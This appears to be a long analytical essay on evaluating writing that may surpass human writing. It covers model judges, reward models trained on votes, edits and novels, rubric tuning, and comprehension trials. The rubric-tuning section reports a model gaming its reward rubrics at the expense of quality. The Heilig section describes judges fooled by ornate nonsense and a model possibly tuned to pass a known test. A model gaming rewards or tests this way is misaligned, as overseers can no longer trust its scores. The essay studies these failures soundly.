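| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 dimensions. Readers scored them significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. With a common correction for running 11 tests, the difference in authenticity would no longer be significant and the difference in elaboration would be borderline.

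### How biased was the judge?

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference a self-preference bias. Llama wrote none of the stories, so the term can only mean a preference for AI writing in general.

The table is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Readers' average scores favoured the AI stories on all 11 dimensions except surprise, so the judge's scores and the readers' mostly favoured the same group. They differed more in the size of the gap, which on novelty was 0.70 points for the judge and 0.15 for readers, and on fluency 0.57 and 0.19.

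Human readers supplied only 441 sets of scores, about 2.2 per story, and a larger group might have found the AI stories better on most dimensions too. Readers could read in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read those versions was reading an AI's sentences, which may have hidden real differences in the prose. The human authors were also forum users rather than established writers.

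There is some evidence that the judge gave higher scores to familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its *perplexity* on a text measures how improbable the actual words were under those predictions. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Stories on which the judge had higher perplexity tended to score lower on all 11 dimensions. The relationship was weak for surprise and creativity but moderate for originality and novelty. It's strange for a story to score lower on originality when its words are harder to predict, though a lower score for fluency makes sense.

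Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human stories in the same order as readers did. They used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of stories. Leaving ties aside,

τ = share of pairs ranked the same way − share ranked the opposite way

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.31 for elaboration (the highest of the 11), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, the judge and the readers would have ranked about 66%, 62% and 51% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

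Part of the disagreement must have come from the readers, because an average of about two readers' scores isn't very reliable. Suppose any two of these readers correlated at 0.31, like the ETS readers in 1961. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of about 0.50. Even a judge that perfectly matched the average of an unlimited number of readers would correlate with these averages at only √0.50, or about 0.71. With normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a τ of about 0.5. Compared with that maximum, the judge's τ of 0.31 for elaboration is respectable, and its 0.23 for creativity is mediocre. Its 0.01 for surprise is still a failure, unless the readers hardly agreed about what was surprising.

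Simpler automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text consists of phrases of five or more words that appear on the web. Its correlation with readers' creativity scores was 0.07. A story can be dull or brilliant whether or not its phrases have been used before.

### When every story gets full marks

On six dimensions, including originality, value and creativity, the judge gave all 100 AI stories the top score of 5 every time. It had no higher score to give a better story, so even one by Chekhov could at best have tied with them. The scores on these dimensions also couldn't show which of the five models wrote best.

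Such a judge would also be useless for training, because if all of a model's attempts get a 5, the scores give no reason to favour any of them.

The human stories also scored near the maximum, averaging 4.90 for creativity. The 100 stories therefore lost about ten points in total, so on a typical run at least 90 or so must have got full marks. The judge's gap of 0.10 between human and AI stories on creativity is about the same as the readers' 0.11, but with the human average so high, it was also the largest gap the scale allowed. The τ of 0.23 depends on the few human stories that the judge marked down.

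Tutone and colleagues found that readers' creativity scores were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no correlation with surprise. They conclude that the judge relied on superficial properties of the text. This may be right, but the same caution applies, because the judge's creativity scores varied too little to show much about which qualities it associated with creativity.

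The instructions may have distorted some of the judge's scores. The judge was to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, while on the readers' scale a 5 meant "excellent". A merely competent story can show clear evidence of fluency. The instructions also had a place for the story but not for its premise, even though usefulness meant how well the story answered that premise, which may be why the judge scored usefulness lowest. Neither problem explains why the judge preferred the AI stories, since it scored both groups under the same instructions. But a different prompt might well have produced fewer perfect scores.

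### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested model judges without relying on readers' scores. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report, describes how he asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He repeated the tests many times.

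The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. The models gave a high rating to one that included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" (an eschaton, in theology, is the end of the world). Heilig found that models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher. They did so even when he switched on their reasoning, which lets them work through a question before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The work had not yet been peer reviewed when The Star reported on it.

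When a model and a few readers disagree about a forum story, either could be right, but it's much harder to defend a high mark for a sentence someone made from ornate language without trying to say anything. Heilig's nonsense works like the planted flaws in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, because the experimenter knows what is wrong with the text before anyone judges it.

However, the plain version is easy to beat. It is clear, but nobody would call it good literature, so a judge asked about literary quality could reasonably give it a low mark. It would be worrying if nonsense matched or beat sentences by good novelists, but the Star doesn't give the scores or report such a comparison. Some modernist poems would also look like nonsense to a reader asked to mark a single line out of 10.

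Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told AFP that the effect was a way to short-circuit an AI's judgment, but he doubted that humans were very different, since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. The disputed winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize give his view some support. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, an essay on one of those stories, calls its metaphors literally nonsensical. The critic suspects that an AI wrote the story, but accepts that people also write prose full of incoherent metaphors, and asks how judges could have praised this story for its "lyrical precision". This is one critic's opinion against the judges', so it doesn't prove that they praised nonsense. Researchers could test Shevlin's suggestion directly by giving Heilig's sentences to ordinary readers and editors.

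Even if people were just as easy to impress, this weakness could do more damage in a model judge, because a model trained on the judge's scores would learn to add ornament. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions, could be exploited.

### Did model judges produce GPT-5's prose?

Heilig has also suggested that the strained metaphors in GPT-5's own fiction arose because OpenAI trained it to write text that other language models would rate highly. If OpenAI did use judges with these tastes, we would expect such prose.

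But the rating experiments don't test this explanation, because they show what GPT models rate highly, not what OpenAI rewarded when it trained them. A model could have learned from human raters to favor ornate prose, both when writing and when judging. Its prose and its ratings would then match even if no model judge had been involved in its training.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) offer a broader explanation in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They argue that language models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them, which would explain why AI works often get better ratings than human ones in controlled studies but can still seem generic and hollow. In their experiment, readers found AI stories kitschier than human ones once the researchers controlled for what each reader meant by "kitsch". If Klinge and colleagues are right, training could explain much of the style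 even if model judges didn't contribute to it in the way Heilig suspects.

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on human ratings and the other on a model judge's ratings, then see which writes more like Heilig's nonsense. OpenAI could also answer part of the question by saying how it scored GPT-5's fiction during training.

### An essay grader that overrates AI

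A judge can overrate AI writing even if it can't write. ETS, the testing organisation behind the 1961 study, has a program called e-rater that scores essays. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, describes a study of AI and human essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, in which e-rater gave the AI essays higher scores than trained human raters did.

Hao, a research director at ETS, explains that e-rater was trained on essays written by people and relies heavily on features such as grammar and organisation. People who write accurate, well-organised prose often reason well too, so a program that measures only prose can usually give their essays about the right score. But it will give the same score to an AI essay with equally good prose and weaker reasoning. The human raters marked the AI essays lower because they followed a rubric that covered reasoning and evidence.

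Hao argues that e-rater isn't flawed and that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is fair to its designers, but the AI essays' scores were still too high. A judge's good agreement with people about human writing is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about AI writing. The evidence is weaker still for writing better than any the judge has learned from, because nobody knows whether the features that used to accompany quality still do.

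This may also explain some of what Tutone and colleagues found. Llama could have favoured the AI stories because they were smooth and detailed, as good human stories often are, without recognising them as similar to its own writing.

### Newer judges, panels and pairwise comparisons

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a newer judge might do better. Tutone and colleagues say that proprietary models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agree slightly more with people about creative work, but they lacked the computing resources to test several judges. Heilig's results are less encouraging, since the fault he found persisted across several versions of GPT-5, even with reasoning added.

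After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. If he was right, a newer model could pass his old test without being a better judge of prose, so researchers would need to write new nonsense for each test.

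A panel of different models would help if the models made different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of *k* judges is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of ten judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single judge's. If the correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) is 0.2, the variance falls to 28%, and if ρ is 0.8, it falls only to 82%. With a ρ of 0.8, even a thousand judges would leave about 80% of the variance.

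Nobody can calculate ρ for literary quality without knowing the stories' true quality, but there are reasons to think it's high. All 13 models in Haverals and Martin's experiment favoured texts labelled as human-written. Jiang and colleagues found that 25 models repeated the same few metaphors. Llama's high scores for stories by five other companies' models also suggest that models from different companies have overlapping tastes. A panel might do better if its members were trained in different ways, for example by including judges trained specifically for literary taste.

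Pairwise comparisons would at least remove the maximum score, as they do for essays, and could separate stories that the judge had scored 5. But a judge that can't detect a difference will guess or choose based on something irrelevant, such as which story came first. Researchers could test for this by collecting pairs in which both stories scored 5 but a large group of readers clearly preferred one, then asking the judge to choose.

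Pairwise comparisons have had mixed results so far. Haverals and Martin's model judges didn't favour GPT-4 over Queneau when the labels were hidden, but a model could judge fairly which version fits a named style and still overrate AI fiction. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested had to pick the better-written text, which ruled out ties, but they did little better than chance.

### Could a model notice what readers miss?

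A model judge may have one advantage over people in assessing writing that is superhuman in the hidden sense, since it might keep track of more correspondences between scenes in a long novel than any reader could. For this advantage to matter, the judge would sometimes have to be right when it disagreed with readers.

The usual way of checking model judges can't identify these cases. Tutone and colleagues treat readers' scores as the standard and any departure from them as the judge's error. This is sensible for stories of a few hundred words, which people can read as closely as they like. But researchers who select judges by their agreement with readers will reject a judge that detects more than readers do, along with those that detect less.

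Researchers could instead test whether a judge finds correspondences they planted themselves and ignores accidental ones. Passing would show that the judge can detect a pattern, but people would still have to decide whether the pattern made the novel better. Researchers should also check that the judge gives low marks to new nonsense like Heilig's. Otherwise, a novel that baffles human readers may get a high score only because it is baffling.

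## Judges and rewards built from human writing

A model that hasn't been trained to judge writing gets its preferences as a by-product of other training. Researchers have tried to do better by training judges on readers' votes, professional edits, published novels or expert prose. Developers can use such a judge's score as a reward when they train a writing model. Whether that reward could lead to superhuman writing depends on how the judge would score a text better than any it was trained on.

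### Votes on amateur stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where Tutone and colleagues also found their human stories. Readers there vote for stories they like, so the votes provide a pairwise comparison between any two stories written to the same prompt.

Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. They required at least ten votes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the two. The longer story still had more votes in 65% of the pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

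This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction agreed with readers at most 70% of the time and usually picked the longer story. Another small judge, trained on 395,000 pairs assembled without regard to posting dates, reached at most 65% agreement.

The main judge gives each story a score, then uses the formula examiners use for comparative judgement to predict which of two stories readers will prefer. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the choice readers made. The penalty is 0.13 if the judge scores the preferred story two points above the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so training mostly corrects the judge's confident mistakes.

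The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of the test pairs. The best trained judge, with only 8 billion parameters, agreed on 78%. A second kind of judge, which only names the winner, did equally well, but its agreement fell to 72% when the researchers trained it to explain its reasoning first.

Agreeing with this forum's readers isn't the same as having good taste. Fein and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the winners and found that readers tended to favour metafiction and dislike sustained first-person narration, though great fiction uses both. The researchers also accept that votes can reflect humour, the time of posting or an author's reputation.

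They then tested the judge on AI fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 people compared the two stories in these pairs, they chose the one the judge had rated higher 56.4% of the time, a small margin for the best and worst of 64.

### Professional edits

Edits are more specific than readers' votes between two stories because they show what was wrong with the text. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained judges on AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had improved, with about eight edits to each. They used 1,000 of the collection's 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs for training. The judge learns to identify the edited version as better and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version.

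The best of these judges scored 74% on a benchmark that combines five datasets, while GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 41%. In two of the datasets, nobody compared the texts, and a celebrated author's paragraph counts as better than an imitation of it by default. AI wrote the imitations in one of these two, where the trained judge scored 99.8% and Pangram, an AI detector, scored 100%. A judge can therefore get a perfect score on that dataset by recognising which paragraphs AI wrote. Without the two datasets, the trained judge's average falls to 68%.

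In a better test, models drafted 100 new passages of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and an editing model produced 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision the judge rated highest, without seeing any scores. The average rank was 1.58 for the top-rated revision, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The random revision was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from the judge's selection.

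An individual writer was also more likely to agree with the judge when its scores for two passages were further apart. The writer preferred the higher-scoring passage only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points.

### The real next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a small model on novels without asking anyone to judge them. They gave the model a summary of a novel so far, notes on its characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. The model reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter. Its reward depended on how much the plan helped a frozen copy of the same model predict the chapter that the novelist wrote.

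They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text's words easier to predict. If *x* is the information about the story, *a* is the plan and *y* is the real chapter, the percentage improvement is

I = [1 − PPL(y given x and a) / PPL(y given x)] × 100

If a plan reduces the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, for example, *I* is 2, which was enough for the full reward of 1. An improvement of at least 1% but less than 2% earned 0.9, one of at least 0.05% but less than 1% earned 0.5, and anything smaller earned nothing. Before training, the model's plans slightly increased perplexity on average, with a mean *I* of −0.06.

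The researchers used 30 novels published in 2024 or later because these were unlikely to be in the model's original training data. They trained the model on 22 and tested it on another four. After training, the average improvement ranged from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction.

People who work in creative writing then compared chapters that the frozen model had written with and without the plans. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison rests on at most 20 judgments, so the first result is borderline significant and the second could easily be due to chance. Across 60 judgments, people's preferences correlated with *I* at 0.33, which suggests that the reward is loosely related to something readers care about. A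 plan might earn reward for including the correct characters or setting, for instance, even though these don't make a chapter good.

In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the model's, so Gurung and Lapata then compared AI chapters only with one another. Their model had only 7 billion parameters, and current models would surely write better chapters. Gurung, Lapata and Nikolay Malkin later used the same reward in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025).

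### Rubrics that put experts first

The most direct way to use human writing is to require the judge to prefer it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. They assumed a good judge should prefer the original.

Acting as judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the models' sections in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they instead scored the sections against rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the models' sections won every time.

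Li and colleagues responded by tuning the rubrics. A model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric of four to six criteria for a given paper. A judge scores the expert's section and the AI's section on each criterion from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average, with a penalty for missing the target length. Another model, the optimiser, is shown where the AI's section scored too well, but not the sections themselves. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour, and the cycle repeats.

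The researchers tuned the rubrics on eight papers and checked them on five others, with Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, as the writer. On those five, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while Muse Spark's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The tuned rubrics also ranked the experts' sections above those of GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8, which hadn't been used as writers in the tuning.

The original rubrics listed the claims and results a section should contain, so they rewarded models for cramming a summary of the whole paper into every section. The tuned rubrics reward leaving things out, which is an improvement, since any editor would recognise the original fault. But some of the new rules are just conventions. For example, the tuned instructions bar exact results from abstracts, apart from broad gains, and cap the score on a criterion at 5 for a single violation. The abstract of *LitBench* breaks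 this rule by giving the 73% and 78% figures, which are probably what most readers want to know.

The researchers next used tuned rubrics as the reward for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model. They repeated the process for stories and for sections of well-reviewed Wikipedia articles. For stories, the model continued novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners for about 300 words. GPT-5.6 gave the scores below, on a scale where the human text gets 10. For papers, the researchers tuned three successive sets of rubrics and reported each model's lowest score.

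| Writer | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

A score of 9.6 doesn't establish that the trained model writes papers almost as well as experts. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred its work to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for papers and 19 to 1 for stories. These are large margins, but the researchers did the judging themselves and didn't compare the trained model's work with the human originals.

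The model also seems to have learned to satisfy the rubrics at the expense of the writing. After one round of training on papers, its score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, while its score on the second set, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets fixed the drop. In stories, its average sentence grew from 13 words before training to 27, compared with 17 in the novels. The researchers then added a second reward for matching the novels' sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features. The average fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the rubrics apparently didn't detect the change.

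### If the experts are no longer the best

Assuming that a good judge prefers expert writing is a useful correction if the assumption is true. It probably is in most cases for continuations of prizewinning novels. It is less certain for papers, because Li and colleagues used Muse Spark's ratings of prose to choose the 13 papers for tuning. Muse Spark may still be able to rank human papers even if it overrates AI ones. Scores from the tuned rubrics support this. High-quality papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions and low-quality papers only 0.37 above, as we would expect if the rubrics measure quality.

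Suppose that the AI's section is better than the expert's in 10% of the training pairs, but the tuning still treats the expert as the winner in all of them. A judge with perfect taste would score 90%, while a judge that only recognised human authorship would score 100%. Any procedure that selects judges by this score will favour the second one. As models improve, that share grows, and so does the advantage of recognising the author over judging the writing.

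The researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". This may help, but when the AI's text is better, the optimiser still has to find reasons to rate it lower, and it can probably find plausible ones. If the AI's introduction explains a difficult idea with an unusually good example, the optimiser could add a criterion that penalises introductions for including examples.

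The stopping rule has the same problem. Li and colleagues' method alternates between tuning the rubrics and training the model until tuning can no longer make the rubrics score the experts' writing above the model's. At best, the model's writing would then be about as good as the experts'. If it became better, another round of tuning would search for rubrics that score it below theirs again.

Some models already scored above 10 on individual sets of paper rubrics, including GPT-5.6, which scored 11.5 on the second set. Li and colleagues report each model's lowest score, so these higher scores did not affect the reported results. They were probably right to disregard them, but GPT-5.6's scores could have been the same if it really had written better sections than the experts.

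Researchers could partly avoid this limit by tuning a rubric once and then leaving it unchanged. The experts' sections averaged only 5.0 out of 10 on the tuned rubrics, so a model could score well above them by being even more selective and concise. Before trusting such scores, the researchers should check that the rubric gives higher scores to writing that improves on expert work. They could have a skilled editor revise the published sections, confirm that readers who don't know which version is which prefer the revisions, and see whether the revisions also score higher on the rubric.

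Next-chapter rewards are more limited, because they score a plan by how easy it makes the novelist's actual chapter to predict. A plan for an equally good or better chapter would usually earn less, because that chapter's words would differ from the novelist's. Training on many novels might still teach a model planning skills that it could combine into something better than any of them, but no one could tell from the reward that this had happened.

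Training on edits doesn't itself impose this limit. It teaches a judge which changes improve a passage, and the judge can apply that to writing of any quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues introduced a limit when they wanted to compare models with great writers. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data, all scored 10, the maximum, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, all scored 7.5. With brief prompts, the retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and AI models medians of 4.8 to 6.6. This order may well be right, but a paragraph better than Annie Ernaux's could at most have tied with hers.

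The Reddit judge has neither problem, because it wasn't trained to rate human writing above AI writing and its scores have no maximum. It is instead limited by the readers whose votes it learned to predict.

### Can a judge surpass its labellers?

A judge trained on people's choices can be more accurate than the people who made them. Suppose 101 raters compare two texts independently, and each has a 55% chance of choosing the better one. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

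P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from 101. This comes to about 0.84. On average, 55.55 raters will be right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the better text usually keeps its majority. With 1,001 raters, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

A trained judge can get the same benefit even if only one person labels each pair. If texts with fresher images win 55% of the comparisons in a large training set, the judge can learn to choose the text with fresher images every time. Its choices would then match any one rater's only 55% of the time, even if it always identified the fresher images correctly. Disagreement with individual raters is therefore weak evidence against a judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their judge agreed more with the majority of three professional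 writers than with the writers individually, as we would expect if it had learned what they had in common.

This also makes the Reddit judge's 56.4% look a little better. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair of AI stories. If each person had a 56.4% chance of choosing the judge's favourite, a majority of 11 people would choose it about two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds is a fairer figure to compare with the 78% on forum stories, which also reflects many readers' votes, but it is still clearly lower.

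The calculation depends on the raters making independent mistakes. Reddit readers may not, since an author's reputation or other people's reactions can sway them. A hundred votes might then be no more reliable than a few independent ones.

Shared bias is worse. If each of the 101 raters has a 55% chance of choosing the wrong text, the same calculation gives an 84% chance that the majority is wrong. A judge trained on the panel's choices would learn the same bias.

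The same raters can be good at one kind of comparison and bad at another. Suppose they choose the better text 60% of the time when both texts are conventional, but only 45% of the time when the better one is unfamiliar and difficult. A majority vote of 101 raters would then be right about 98% of the time on the conventional texts and 16% of the time on the others. Researchers who tested the judge mostly on conventional writing would think it was excellent. But superhuman writing could easily be unfamiliar and difficult, in which case the judge would usually reject it.

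Testing a judge on better writing than its labellers judged may show whether it has surpassed them. Fein and colleagues tried their Reddit judge on one of the datasets from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, in which writing students had imitated award-winning authors. It chose the author's paragraph over the student's 67% of the time, about as often as the judge trained on professional edits. Amateurs' votes on amateur stories may therefore be enough to train a judge that can recognise writing better than the amateurs' own. But nobody asked the forum's readers to judge the same paragraphs, so they might have done just as well. The author's paragraph is also always labelled as the better one, although a good student must sometimes write the better paragraph.

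## Comprehension tests as a check on explanatory writing

Researchers can test an explanation by measuring what readers understand after reading it, without asking anyone how well written it is. If people who read one version of a text answer more questions correctly than people who read another, the first version has taught its readers more about the points tested. Whoever marks the answers needs only an answer key. Unlike a next-chapter reward, the score doesn't fall merely because a text departs from what a human wrote.

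The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the questions and answers before the new text exists, and keep them from whoever writes it.
2. Assign readers to the versions at random, so that neither version gets the better readers.
3. Mark the answers against the key.
4. Check the new text against its source for facts that it has lost, changed or added.

The last step is necessary because a false text can be very easy to understand.

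### Google's simplification trial

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini to rewrite 31 short excerpts in easier language and keep all the information. The excerpts came from medical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and news about aerospace and computing. Google Research's *Making complex text understandable* distinguishes this kind of simplification from summarising, which may drop information, and from explaining, which often adds it.

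The researchers wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions about each original excerpt, without seeing Gemini's version. The participants were adults who each read all the excerpts in one subject, in which they had no background. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and to answer the questions with or without the text on screen. The abstract gives 4,563 participants, but the paper's tables add up to 4,813, and only the larger number fits the reported 49,582 answers.

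With the text visible, readers of the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Guessing alone would score 20%, so if every reader either knew an answer or guessed, the share who knew rose from about 30% to 35%. When the text disappeared before the questions, accuracy fell by up to about nine points for both versions, but the gain was still about four points.

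Most of the gain came from medicine. Without the five medical excerpts, the overall gain would be about 1.8 points instead of 3.9. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points on the medical papers, 5.5 on finance, 3.8 on aerospace and computing, and 3.5 on law. Guidroz and colleagues don't mention a gain in biology or in literature and philosophy. Given the overall gain, accuracy in those two subjects must have fallen by about two points on average, though a fall that small could easily be chance.

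Readers of the simplified versions also found the task easier, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. Their confidence rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy. The researchers conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for measuring comprehension.

As in the MFA study, the confidence interval accounts for variation among readers but not among texts, so a different set of five medical excerpts might have produced a much smaller gain or a larger one.

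### AI explanations against expert ones

The medical excerpts came from papers written for researchers, so a good science journalist might have helped the public as much as Gemini did, or more. To support a superhuman claim, the trial would have to replace the originals with explanations by the best human explainers, written for the same readers and at the same length, with time to revise. Experimenters could commission explanations from many admired teachers and writers, test them all, and then compare the highest scorers with the model's text on new readers, since the top scores in the first round will probably owe a little to luck.

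No trial described here went that far, but several compared AI with human explainers of some kind. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written summaries for the public. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, following different instructions. The 150 participants gave the human and AI summaries similar ratings but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. GPT-4's summaries had scored as easier to read on standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence length.

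This is good evidence that a comprehension test can detect a difference readers don't notice, but weaker evidence about who explains better. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the method description doesn't specify which text it used. Questions based on the human summaries would have favoured those summaries, since GPT-4 had no access to them when it selected details for its own. GPT-4 is also several generations old. According to an article in The Conversation, excerpted by Neuroscience News, a study by Markowitz found the opposite result, with the public understanding scientific papers better from GPT-4's summaries than from human-written ones.

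Two other comparisons relied on ratings. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), 13 assessors read public summaries of medical evidence from Cochrane, a network that reviews clinical research. They would have submitted 64% of ChatGPT's summaries for publication and 36% of the human ones. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists scored slightly higher than three models on a rubric. Given the result from Guo and colleagues, neither study is strong evidence of what readers would have understood.

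Readers scored higher on a comprehension test with a newer model than with Cochrane's summaries. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three of Cochrane's summaries and answered questions about them. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a personal summary. They averaged 9.83 correct answers with the chatbot and 9.03 with Cochrane's summaries (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.21 to 1.39).

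The summaries themselves may not explain the better results, because participants had also discussed each topic with the chatbot beforehand. The Cochrane summaries always came first, so practice may also have helped with the later ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Cochrane's writers also had to produce one text for everybody. If a model's advantage is that it can adapt to each reader, it should be compared with a human expert who can also talk to the reader first.

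*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, made that comparison. It analysed results from 2,383 students on questions modelled on the GRE, the graduate admissions test. Students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. Former GRE question writers wrote both tests, and no tutor saw the second one. The AI tutors taught by typed chat and the human tutors by video call.

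Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. They gained about six points more than students who watched the videos. The average AI tutor in the study was therefore about as good as the average human tutor, and is unlikely to have been better by much more than a point.

Northcutt and colleagues also report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven GRE subject areas. This is weak evidence that the AI tutors were better, because there were 13 of them. Even if all 13 had been exactly as good as the human tutors, at least one would have beaten the human average by luck in almost every area. A different AI tutor led in each area, which is also what we would expect from luck. Choosing the best human tutor in each area would have favoured the humans in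 the same way.

One AI tutor produced gains equivalent to the human tutors' for about seven cents a session, while the researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour. Teaching as well as a person for less than a thousandth of the price would be very valuable, but it isn't superhuman when judged by outcomes.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) came closer to showing an advantage. In this trial in British classrooms, students did 5.5 points better on a new topic after working with LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, than after working with a human tutor. The interval for that difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Human tutors also supervised the model, so the result is partly due to them.

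All of this tests tutoring, where a tutor can correct a misunderstanding as soon as it appears. A writer has to anticipate misunderstandings, so a model could be excellent at tutoring and mediocre at writing explanations.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose 60% of readers answer a question correctly after the best human explanation and 64% after a model's. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with one question per reader, the number of readers needed for each version is

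n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.64, so *n* is 10.5 × 0.4704 / 0.0016, or about 3,100. Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% would take about 50,000 readers for each version.

As with votes in the Arena, halving the difference between two explanations roughly quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it. But a voter who can't see why one text is better only adds noise. A reader in a comprehension test only has to answer the question, so her answer can be evidence that an explanation is the best ever written even if she thinks it's nothing special.

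Asking each reader several questions makes the test cheaper because it requires fewer readers. If any two answers by the same reader correlate at ρ, then asking *m* questions multiplies the number of readers needed by (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. The width of the Google trial's confidence interval implies a ρ of roughly 0.15, so asking ten questions each would reduce the number of readers needed per group from 3,100 to about 730. At the $8 an hour that Chan and colleagues paid their participants, two groups of 730 people reading for 15 minutes would cost about $2,900. The trial would still need many different texts to support a general claim about the writer.

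### Better scores without better explanations

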